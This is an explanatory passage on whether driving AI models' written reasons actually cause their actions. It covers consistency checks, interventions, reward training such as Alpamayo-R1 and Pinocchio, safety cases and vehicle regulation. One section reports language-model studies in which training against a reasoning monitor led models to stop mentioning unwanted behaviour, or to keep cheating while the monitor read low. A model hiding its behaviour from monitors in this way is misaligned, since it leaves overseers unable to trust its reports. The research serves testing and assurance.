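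A verified agent can also do a narrower job than driving. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses one as the safety function of a ground robot and checks with AJPF that it meets the formal safety requirements. A car could similarly combine a learned planner with a small verified agent that steps in only when it believes a collision is near. The learned planner would keep most of its performance, and the agent would need few enough beliefs to make checking practical. Testers could then concentrate on whether those beliefs are true.

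## What happens when a system is trained to explain well?

Once a release test grades a car's stated reasons, developers will train its model to score well. A model that loses points for writing "yield" and then driving on may learn to yield, which makes the car safer. It may also learn to write whatever the grader accepts, in which case a good grade is weak evidence of how the model drives.

A short calculation shows how much evidence a test can lose. Suppose that half of all candidate models act on their stated reasons, and that 90 per cent of these pass a test of explanations, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The probability that a passing model acts on its reasons is

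0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If training for the test raises the lower pass rate to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, the probability that a passing model acts on its reasons drops to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53. A pass then barely raises that probability above the initial 0.5, because most models pass whether or not they act on their reasons. Training might also increase the share of models that do, so a developer has to measure both effects.

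### Rewards for reasons

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 for its explanations in the last of three stages. The model had already learned to output trajectories and to imitate labelled reasoning, using 700,000 video segments. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it produces several outputs for the same scene, each with a trace and a trajectory. Training makes the outputs that score above the group's average more likely, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. *Alpamayo-R1* describes three rewards:

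- For reasoning, a large language model compares the trace with the labelled one and grades it from 0 to 5.
- For consistency, the rule-based matcher gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch or a trace it can't parse.
- For the trajectory, the reward falls with distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

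| Training | Distance from human path (m) | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Both, plus a safety reward | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

When NVIDIA rewarded reasoning alone, the reasoning grade rose by 45 per cent, but consistency between the reasoning and the planned trajectory fell. The grader is given a camera image and the two reasoning traces but not the trajectory, so it can't penalise good reasoning that doesn't match the plan.

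Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and brought the path closer to the human driver's, even though this combination did not reward closeness directly. A likely reason is that one reward pulls the trace towards the labelled decision and the other pulls the path towards the trace. In one example, the earlier model's trace included a stop and then a restart, but its path did not include the restart. After training, the path included both.

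The gain in the reasoning grade is less certain, because the same kind of critic produced both the reward and the final grade. The consistency score has a similar weakness if NVIDIA computed it with the matcher. Yu and colleagues' reconstruction of that matcher missed most inconsistent pairs, so there could be many mismatches despite a score of 0.85.

### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues checked whether reinforcement learning had improved the Alpamayo models' reasons as well as their paths. They compared versions from before and after this training on 200 driving samples. An annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' reasoning traces, then judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

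The later version often planned the better path even when its trace was no better. Its sideways position improved most reliably when its trace was also better, but it also improved when neither trace matched the scene and when the earlier version's trace was better.

The researchers call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. They split the 200 samples into six groups, so some comparisons rest on few cases. If the path improves while the reasoning trace stays the same, the model may still be using the trace, since a planner could learn to carry out "slow down" more precisely.

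### Five checks and a proposition

To test reasoning in more detail, Foutter and colleagues had their own model write three things before its trajectory a. From the camera image o, it writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a manoeuvre z₃. At the crosswalk these might be "A pedestrian is waiting at a marked crosswalk", "The pedestrian has priority, so the car should stop before the line" and "Yield, keep lane". A judge then answers five questions:

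1. Does the description match the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the trajectory do what the justification describes?

The last question can catch a car that slows, as "yield" permits, but rolls over the line. Each answer R is 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent, and the overall result is their product:

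F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

A single failure therefore makes F zero.

The researchers define faithfulness strictly, as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before it:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

If a tester changes the manoeuvre to "turn right", a faithful model must plan a right turn and must not return to the original path because of the image. The proposition is that a faithful model always has F = 1 when the judge is perfect. The proof is that each step comes only from the previous one, so its content must be traceable to that step, and a perfect judge will find the two consistent. The justification can affect the trajectory only through the manoeuvre, so the argument also covers question 5. A model that fails any check is therefore not faithful.

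A system can pass all five checks even if its explanation played no part in its decision. Suppose one car plans its stop from the word "yield" in its explanation. Another plans its stop from the brake lights ahead, and a separate component writes a matching explanation about the pedestrian. Both cars pass, but a tester can tell them apart by changing "yield" to "keep the current speed" and having each car plan again. The first car then drives on, while the second still stops.

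Even the proof of the forward direction assumes that a step produced by the previous one also follows logically from it, but a model could plan entirely from its text and still misuse it. ORION braked more when Nguyen and colleagues inserted an instruction to accelerate. A failed check can therefore mean either that the text did not produce the action or that it did and the model misused the text. A tester has reason to reject the car in either case.

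The strict chain would also be very hard to achieve in a practical car. A planner that receives only "yield, keep lane" has no information about where the crosswalk is, so it also needs the image. With the image, though, it could plan without the text.

### Training against the checks

Foutter and colleagues turned the five checks into a reward. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge 40,000 driving records, some with deliberate inconsistencies. On a sample of 100 records, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's verdicts. Pinocchio estimates the probability c that each pair is consistent, and the reward is

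−ADE + Σ log c

plus a term for using the right format. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 points and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3, so one clear failure outweighs several slight doubts.

They trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany, with Gemini as the judge.

| Reward | Distance from human path (m) | Passes all five checks (%) | Description matches image (%) | Trajectory fits manoeuvre (%) |
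|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 60.1 |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 78.3 |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 |

The paper reports improvements in faithfulness of 4 and 18 per cent over the two closest kinds of training. These are differences in percentage points, 61.4 against 57.5 and 43.4. The scores measure consistency, which the proposition shows is not enough for faithfulness. The model trained with Pinocchio did best on the checks that involve the trajectory. It did less well on describing the scene and justifying a decision from that description, where Pinocchio itself was least accurate.

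The gain is harder to interpret because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final test. If Gemini wrongly accepts a kind of error, training can encourage that error and the test will count it as a success. The human annotators checked Gemini on records from before this training, so their agreement with it may not hold for what the trained model writes. Gemini's instructions also allow vague justifications that make no specific claim about motion. A tester could count the specific claims in the traces before and after training to see whether the model had become vaguer.

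The researchers also painted hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes and tested the models on them. Their model's trace and path both responded appropriately, and for the same reason, in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, which amounts to about five scenes against three. The path alone responded in 31.8 per cent of cases, against 15.4 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24.2 per cent for the model rewarded only for path accuracy. The last comparison is fairer because both models started from the same version. The researchers treat these results as a rough indication, since none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

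### What language models leave out

Research on language models gives stronger reason for caution about training against a grader. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reviews experiments in which the reward included a monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning. This improved performance and reduced unwanted behaviour to some degree, but it could also lead a model to stop mentioning the behaviour while continuing it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports the same low monitor score in training runs where the model rarely cheated and in runs where it cheated almost every time.

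Driving models may respond differently to this pressure. But the language-model studies that Foutter and colleagues cite also found that, in ordinary use, a model's reasoning did not always reflect how it reached its answer. Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately, so a tester should not rely only on those a developer supplies.

### Making the decision bind the plan

Another approach is to design the system so that its stated decision controls the plan. Wagner and colleagues did this by running stated actions through equations of motion, which would have made the best planners drive worse. *Commit2Drive* keeps a learned planner and trains it to obey:

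1. The perception component produces short factual sentences about the scene, which rule out unsafe or illegal decisions.
2. The language model chooses to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and gives a target speed or stopping distance.
3. A lookup table and a small network convert this choice into a numerical code, without using the language model's internal values.
4. The planner combines the code with its own information about the scene and produces a trajectory.

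A planner that learns only from recordings could ignore the code. Each recorded scene has one decision and one path, and the planner can often predict the path from the images alone. The researchers therefore generated paths for the other permissible decisions and trained the planner on those too. Without these extra paths, the plan contradicted the decision on 25 per cent of frames, up from 2 per cent.

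On validation recordings, the finished model's plan contradicted its decision in 0.4 per cent of frames, compared with 66.4 per cent for MindDrive, the model it builds on. When the researchers forced a different decision, the plan followed it at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for MindDrive. This is direct evidence that the decision controls the planned speed. On the same hardware, the model completed 55.9 per cent of simulated routes, compared with 46.6 per cent for MindDrive. However, the planner was only trained to follow the decision, and no mechanism enforces this while the car is driving.

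A tester also has to check what the car does after planning. In closed-loop driving, the car's motion failed to match the stated decision in 52.4 per cent of frames, although the plan contradicted it in only 1.8 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to replanning, which can replace a plan before the car finishes carrying it out. Steering needs separate tests because the stated decisions cover only speed.

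The design doesn't show why the model made its decision. At the crosswalk, the planner receives "stop" and a distance, with no mention of a pedestrian or the lead car's brake lights. The tester still has to erase the lead car to find out which one caused the decision.

### Planning before the text exists

A model can also learn from written reasons without using them to plan. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a driving model trained on 3.8 million driving events. In closed-loop simulation, the version that learned no written reasoning scored 46.4 per cent, and the version that wrote a reasoning trace and planned from it scored 52.3 per cent. The third version, also called TacitVLA, learned to write traces, but its planner had no access to them. It scored 52.5 per cent. Learning to write reasons evidently improved the driving, but planning from them did not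 raise the overall score further. The version that planned from its trace did have slightly fewer at-fault collisions, in 5.5 per cent of scenes against 6.7.

TacitVLA can drive without producing any text, which cuts planning time from 269 to 127 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues suggest that it could write its reasons while the car carries out the plan, to help people interpret the driving. That would be a working version of the counterexample to the proposition, because the text could pass all five checks but editing it could not change the plan it accompanies. As with OneVL, the text might still be accurate.

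Other designs reason in internal values rather than words. The driving model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) alternates between tokens for possible actions and tokens for how the scene might develop. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots, partly to save time.

Designs with hidden reasoning rule out tests that depend on text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) points out that a tester can read a written trace and replace it before the model produces its actions. Hidden reasoning rarely allows this. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) compares six designs for robots and similar systems, and lists only its own as having an intermediate decision that remains addressable while the model runs.

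Tang and colleagues argue that unreadable reasoning may be worth having if it helps a car avoid collisions. A tester can still alter the images, measure the driving and train probes on the internal values, as Cercola and colleagues did. But the tester can no longer quickly compare a sentence with a camera image, and has to suspect a fault before designing an experiment to find it.

### Keeping the test out of the training

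Testers can protect an explanation test by keeping some checks out of training. When NVIDIA used only the reasoning grade as a reward, the separate consistency score showed that the plans matched the text less and less. Once consistency also became a reward, it could no longer serve as an independent check. A tester would then need a different judge, preferably including people who read what the finished model writes.

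Testers should also use interventions that the developer never used in training. Forcing a speed decision is a weak test of Commit2Drive's general reliability, because its planner trained on alternative decisions of this kind. A tester could instead replace one of the factual sentences about the scene with a false one, or move the pedestrian to the other kerb.

Keeping a test secret is easier if separate teams do the training and the testing. Even a developer who never trains on the test can wear it down by trying repeatedly. Suppose that an unfaithful model has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the developer submits ten versions with independent chances. The probability that at least one passes is

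1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The testing team can limit this by restricting the number of attempts and using new scenes each time. But if the team keeps the details secret, a developer learns only that a car failed and can't easily repair it. The testers could release the details of each failed scene and then retire that scene from future tests.

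## What does an explanation prove in an assurance case?

The people who decide whether to release a car need more than a grounding rate or an intervention effect. They need to know what each result supports and what could still be wrong. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that others can check it. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

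*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the car yields to pedestrians at marked crosswalks". Evidence consists of artefacts that establish facts, such as test results. An argument is the rule that shows why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers also record the context in which the claim applies, such as the town, the weather and the software version.

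Engineers commonly draw the parts of an assurance case in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles stand for claims, called goals, and circles stand for evidence, called solutions. A slanted box holds the strategy for splitting a goal into smaller ones, and a diamond marks a part that still needs work. The other notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), named after its three parts. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that both notations show an argument's structure but give little help in judging whether its content is right. They add that engineers sometimes draw a GSN diagram only after making the decisions it is supposed to guide.

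In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter version of CAE in which each step should be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its supporting claims are. For example, an engineer who argues that a car is safe because it handles each of ten hazards also needs evidence that the list of ten is complete. A statement that justifies a step like this is called a side claim.

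Their framework also requires engineers to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. A rebutting defeater, such as a recording of the car driving past a waiting pedestrian, suggests that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if engineers discovered that every test scene had another car braking ahead, the tests would no longer show that the car yields to pedestrians, though it still might.

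Engineers can refute a defeater, reduce its effect, or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that the framework leaves practitioners to set the threshold for an acceptable doubt. One simple measure counts the defeaters that engineers have resolved, so 3|4 means three out of four, though the fourth could matter more than the other three together. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that confidence rises with each resolved defeater, but that the measure doesn't define by how much.

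### The right explanation for the right person

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable GSN argument for the claim that a model is interpretable enough in its intended context. It has several parts:

- **Method.** The explanation must be of the type that the claim requires, and faithful enough to the model.
- **Time.** It must arrive when someone can use it. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident.
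- **Setting and audience.** It must reach the people who need it, where they work.
- **Format.** Those people must be able to understand it.

Ward and Habli's example is a system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map. Ward and Habli call this two-step explanation faithful by definition, because it is the structure of the system itself. But the structure doesn't show why the second network chose its diagnosis, and neither network is interpretable on its own.

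They also warn that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still mislead. It may miss the causal relationships, change greatly when the input changes slightly, or be one of several explanations that match equally well.

In the crosswalk example, the audience before release is the tester and whoever approves the car. A sentence on the passenger's screen wouldn't suit them, because they need to know how often such sentences are wrong. Even if every part of the pattern holds, it establishes only that people can understand the model, which may still be dangerous.

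Some explanation methods can't produce output in the form that a claim requires, which makes it harder to choose the right method. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria from four safety standards and guides. One criterion requires a directed chain of causes from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour. Even an accurate ranking of influential features can't meet this criterion, because it contains no causal links.

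The researchers scored six kinds of explanation against the criteria. Structural causal models (diagrams of causes and effects) met 16, partly met 3 and failed none. Reasoning traces met 3, partly met 9 and failed 7. These scores depend on a strict reading of "causal", and the researchers acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less.

An explanation can have the right form and still have the wrong content. For example, a causal model fitted to data from a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model linked only three of seven kinds of image corruption to changes in the trajectory. A simple comparison of clean and corrupted images detected an effect for all seven.

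### Taking patients off a ventilator

The most complete worked example comes from medicine. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, wrote a partial safety case for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to reinsert it urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction is timely.

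The network scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, the best of the models that people can read directly, scored 0.827. The researchers chose the network for its performance and used three post-hoc methods to explain it.

| Method | What it showed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, which estimate how each training case affected a prediction | Including patients whose tube removal had failed made one prediction worse | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement |
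| DeepLIFT, which scores each input against a reference value | Alertness, oxygen and ventilator settings mattered most, while ethnicity, gender and age hardly mattered | The model relies on clinically valid factors |
| DiCE, which searches for input changes that reverse a prediction | For one patient, the smallest change it found altered 5 of 25 inputs | The prediction is robust |

For the first result, Jia and colleagues trained two networks, one with and one without failed removals, the patients who had needed a new tube within 48 hours. They then picked a patient whom the first network had classified as ready to come off the ventilator but who should have stayed on it. Three of the 15 training cases that most harmed this prediction were failed removals, and the researchers decided to exclude such patients. This is weak evidence, because if failed removals made up a fifth of the training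 cases, about three would appear in a random 15.

The DeepLIFT ranking agreed with a published clinical checklist and with clinicians' opinions, which shows that the explanation is plausible. The safety case includes a separate claim that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice, but supports it with reasons about the method in general. The researchers could have tested the ranking on this network, for example by altering a patient's alertness score and measuring how much the prediction changed.

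DiCE shows that certain changes reverse the prediction, but showing that no smaller change would do so requires a formal proof, which DiCE doesn't provide. Jia and colleagues recognise that one patient isn't enough, and they mark the robustness claim as unfinished in their diagram.

They conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". A hospital would often need clinical trials as well. Researchers also lack agreed measures for comparing explanation methods. Because an explanation only describes what a model does, clinicians still have to judge whether the model should do it.

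*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group at the University of York, gives a stronger example of what explanations add. It compares two ventilator networks with accuracies of 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. DeepLIFT gave age and gender almost no importance in the first network but more in the second. The first network also relied more on factors that a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator who saw only the accuracy figures would have little reason to prefer either network, but the explanations give the regulator a difference to investigate. McDermid and colleagues caution that the first network isn't necessarily less biased, since a model that ignores gender can still treat men and women unfairly.

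### A car that takes instructions

Some driving VLAs accept spoken or written instructions, so a passenger can ask for something dangerous. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one of them, SimLingo. Its example hazards include an instruction to reverse when someone is behind the car, and badly timed instructions to turn, accelerate or overtake.

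The researchers began with a standard hazard analysis. They listed five functions of the system, such as processing camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and considered how each could fail in nine situations, such as changing lanes or reversing. They rated each hazard for severity, likelihood and how well someone could control it. They then added "safe events", in which the car should obey, because a car that refused every instruction would avoid the dangerous ones but might never reach its destination.

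The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context limits this to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Two of the claims below the top claim are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, and each splits into claims about particular situations. For every claim at the lowest level, an engineer looks for supporting evidence in the system's documentation and outputs. An engineer who looks for support may overlook evidence against a claim, so the procedure would be better with an equally systematic search for defeaters.

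Evidence for a claim about how a vehicle handles instructions has to cover both what the model writes and what the vehicle does. Suppose a passenger says "drive on" while a pedestrian is waiting at the crosswalk. If the model writes a refusal and then drives on, the refusal is no evidence of safety. If it writes "driving on" and stops, the pedestrian is safe, but the tester knows not to rely on the text. The tester should therefore base the safety claim on the manoeuvre and record separately whether the text matched it.

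One of SimLingo's five listed functions is to provide commentary that fits the driving scene, a form of grounding. The two argument patterns cover only instruction handling, not whether the commentary gives the real reason for a manoeuvre. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues plan to add explainability.

### An argument for the crosswalk

A tester could use the checks from earlier sections to support a claim about why a car stops, such as "the car stops because of pedestrians". Suppose the context for this claim is marked crosswalks in one town, in daylight, with one version of the software. The results below are invented.

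| Evidence | Result | Sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding rate: traces that describe the pedestrian correctly | 95% | 285 of 300 traces | 92–97% |
| Consistency rate: correct traces whose planned path carries out the stated manoeuvre | 90% | 256 of 285 traces | 86–93% |
| Intervention effect: stop rate with the pedestrian minus stop rate without | 93 points | 200 of 200 stops with, 14 of 200 without | 88–96 points |

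For the intervention, the tester runs 200 simulated scenes twice, once with the pedestrian and once without, with no car ahead in either run. Each run begins before the autonomous car would start to slow, so the model can't continue braking that is already in its motion history.

The argument is that the two runs differ only in whether the pedestrian is present, so the pedestrian must account for the difference in stopping. It needs the side claims that removing the pedestrian changed nothing else in the scene and that the car responds to simulated pedestrians much as it does to real ones.

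Only the third result supports the word "because". A car that copies the car ahead could match the first two results and would fail only the intervention. The first two results instead support the claim that a person can learn from the trace what is in front of the car and what the car is about to do. That claim matters if the developer wants to use traces for monitoring or for investigating accidents.

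### Which doubts can outcome tests answer?

Someone reviewing this argument could raise at least four defeaters.

| Defeater | What outcome tests can show | What else the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| The trace is unfaithful | Nothing, because a stop looks the same whether or not the text influenced it | Edit the trace and have the model plan again, with a paraphrase as a control |
| The sample is unrepresentative | Which situations occur in the town, how often, and whether the car stops in them | Repeat the intervention in the situations that the sample missed |
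| The judge makes mistakes | Where the car went, but not whether the trace was right about the scene | Have several people judge the same traces independently |
| The model has changed since the test | Whether the new version still stops | Repeat all three measurements on the new version |

An unfaithful trace undermines any claim that the text controls the car, but not the intervention result, which doesn't use the text. A tester who can't show that the trace is faithful can still support the claim about pedestrians without it.

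The intervals in the first table cover only chance variation in the sample, so errors by the judge are easy to overlook. If the judge missed half of all mismatches between trace and path and never raised a false alarm, the 29 recorded mismatches would imply about 58 in total. The true consistency rate would then be about 80 per cent, well below the reported interval. Judge errors affect the intervention result less, because software can measure whether the car stopped.

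Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update outside the system owner's control. Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations after every update. Repeating the outcome tests isn't enough because, as the two ventilator networks show, a new version could perform as well as the old one but rely on different features.

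### Explanations or independent checks?

McDermid and colleagues make the broadest case for explanations because they consider a system's whole life. Before release, developers and regulators need to know how the model behaves in general. After an accident, investigators also need the reasons for a particular decision. A doctor who uses a model needs a reason alongside each prediction. They doubt that a self-driving car's momentary explanations would help its driver, but think these would be useful for investigating incidents. They also suggest that explanations from a system in use could update its assurance case.

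They expect explanations to become more important because assurance for machine learning is unlikely to become as rigorous as it is for conventional software. An autonomous system takes over decisions that people used to make, and showing how it decides is one way to gain confidence in it. But they don't think explanations can justify a system. The people who chose its data and design still have to give their own reasons.

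Others, including Rushby and Bloomfield, would base assurance on a system's architecture and on independent checks. A developer would then place a simpler checker around the learned planner, such as a program that brakes when an object is within stopping distance. The checker works without an explanation of why the planner chose its path.

The approach can greatly reduce testing because the planner and the checker can be tested separately. Suppose the planner fails in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous situations and the checker misses 1 in 100 of those failures. Both then fail in 1 of every 100,000 situations. By the 3/n rule, showing this for the whole car would take 300,000 situations without a failure, while testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 situations for the planner and 300 planner failures for the checker.

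The saving depends on the two parts failing independently. If a tenth of the planner's failures happen in fog that also blinds the checker, both fail at a rate of

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000, which is 11 times as often. Interventions can help a tester find such a shared weakness. By adding fog to test scenes, or hiding one object at a time, the tester can see whether the planner and the checker depend on the same cues.

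A simple checker may also miss many dangers. The one Yu, Feng and Elbaum tried missed more than half of the unsafe trajectories.

Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that an assurance case should show that the people who approve a system understand its risks well enough to take responsibility for it. He worries that automated tools will produce cases that read well but nobody understands. People tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Bloomfield calls an account that is coherent but not tied to evidence "a delusion".

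Bloomfield proposes that each person involved in the decision write down what they understand, so that others can challenge it. Before seeing the result of the intervention at the crosswalk, a manager could predict what the car will do when a pedestrian is alone. Reading the traces has improved the manager's understanding if it makes such predictions more accurate, but has done harm if it only makes the manager more confident.

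### Can explanations replace test miles?

The intervention at the crosswalk can't replace a large number of ordinary tests for measuring how often the car fails. The car stopped for all 200 pedestrians, but by the 3/n rule it could still drive past as many as 1 in 67.

The intervention is much better at distinguishing between two kinds of car. Take the copying car from earlier, which fails in 1 of every 2,000 random scenarios, and a sound car that fails in 1 of every 10,000. Suppose that the tester initially considers them equally likely, and that a sound car has a 95 per cent chance of passing the intervention test and a copying car 5 per cent. The 5 per cent allows for flaws in the experiment, such as simulated images that change how the car behaves. A pass then raises the probability that the car is sound from 50 to 95 per cent. To reach the same probability from random scenarios alone,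 the tester would need n of them without a failure, where

(0.9999 / 0.9995)ⁿ = 19, which gives n ≈ 7,400

On this one question, 200 scenes run twice do the work of about 7,400 random scenarios.

The saving doesn't extend to faults nobody has suspected. Suppose a third kind of car yields to people on foot but not to people in wheelchairs. If none of the 200 scenes includes a wheelchair, this car passes as easily as the sound one, so the tester is no closer to ruling it out. Random driving can expose any fault that occurs often enough, even one the tester hasn't thought of.

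Explanation evidence can also change how much weight the miles already driven should carry. If a car stops for pedestrians by copying the car ahead, a good record in one town is poor evidence of how it will drive in a town where people often cross with no other car in front of it. If the intervention shows that the car responds to the pedestrians themselves, the tester has better grounds for counting those miles in the new town. If the car responds to the brake lights ahead, the tester should discount those miles and use the remaining test budget on crosswalks with no car in front.

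## Do regulators ask for explanations before approval?

By late 2026, the main rules for self-driving vehicles in Europe and the United States did not clearly require a manufacturer to prove why its car makes a decision. They did require other kinds of explanation. At the crosswalk, a manufacturer could have any of three duties:

- **Document the design.** The manufacturer describes how it built, trained and tested the software that handles pedestrians.
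- **Record data.** The car stores what happened, so that investigators can explain a crash.
- **Show reasons before approval.** The manufacturer demonstrates that the car stops because of the pedestrian.

A car that only copies the car ahead could satisfy the first two, because its manufacturer could describe the training honestly and the car could accurately record a collision with a person.

### Type approval in the European Union

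Under type approval, a public authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies this process to driverless vehicles that work in a fixed area, follow a fixed route or park themselves. The original text, which the EU has since amended, requires the manufacturer to prepare a short information document, a fuller set of documents for the authority, and a confidential safety analysis that the manufacturer keeps but must open to inspection.

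The manufacturer must show how it determined the system's logic, and its safety analysis must cover the decision-making process. The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the system's functions implement it. It then tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic, and the results must match the manufacturer's description.

The provision closest to an explanation test requires the manufacturer to list all input variables and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. If a car brakes according to its measured distance from a pedestrian, the manufacturer can describe that effect in a sentence. The inputs of an end-to-end model are mostly pixels, and a description of each pixel's effect would be useless to the authority. The manufacturer could instead describe the effects of pedestrians and brake lights, but it would need interventions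 to show that the description was true, and the text doesn't specify any.

An authority could still run an intervention itself, because it may add its own scenarios to the track tests. It could stage the crosswalk scenario with a dummy pedestrian, once with a car braking ahead and once with no car ahead.

The EU rules on recording require the car to store the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for each listed event. The list includes collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and lane changes, but not ordinary stops, so a car that drives past a waiting pedestrian without hitting anyone may record nothing about it. The recorded time may be wrong by up to a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 14 metres, so investigators would also need the separate event data recorder. The recording rules do not require anyone to check that the stored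 reason produced the decision.

### The United Nations regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted for identical rules under two agreements. Under a 1958 agreement, which covers the EU, Japan and Britain, a vehicle from one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition.

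Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in late 2026, and UN officials expected it to take effect in January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent members of the agreement a formal notice giving them six months to object. The regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026), however, expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month.

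Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads. They will also need audited procedures for managing safety. Under the 1958 agreement, a national approval authority examines this material. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

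*Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, summarises the draft in six groups of provisions: general driving requirements, interactions with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring after release. Reasons for decisions are not a separate item, but they could still come up in the safety case if a manufacturer claims that its car stops because of pedestrians and has to support the claim.

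The January draft also requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data and, separately, manufacturers to report serious events, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply the required safety level, which is that of a competent and careful human driver. This would explain how the manufacturer judged the car, but not why the car acts as it does.

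Some governments consider the rules incomplete for end-to-end models. In October 2026, Japan raised concerns about limited visibility into how these models make decisions and about how investigators would find the cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs summarises Japan's proposal as three steps: identify the issues, discuss possible requirements specific to these models, then consider amendments.

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in the same month. Authorities would regulate how manufacturers handle data, develop models and control changes, so they would not need AI test procedures for each product or a new approval for each model update. The risk is that an update may change which features a model relies on, as the two ventilator networks illustrate. A manufacturer could repeat its interventions after every update as part of the approved process, but the authority might never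 look at the results.

### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines both terms by the vehicle's behaviour. "Safely" means driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means driving with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A company must satisfy the government that the vehicle meets both requirements and take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives.

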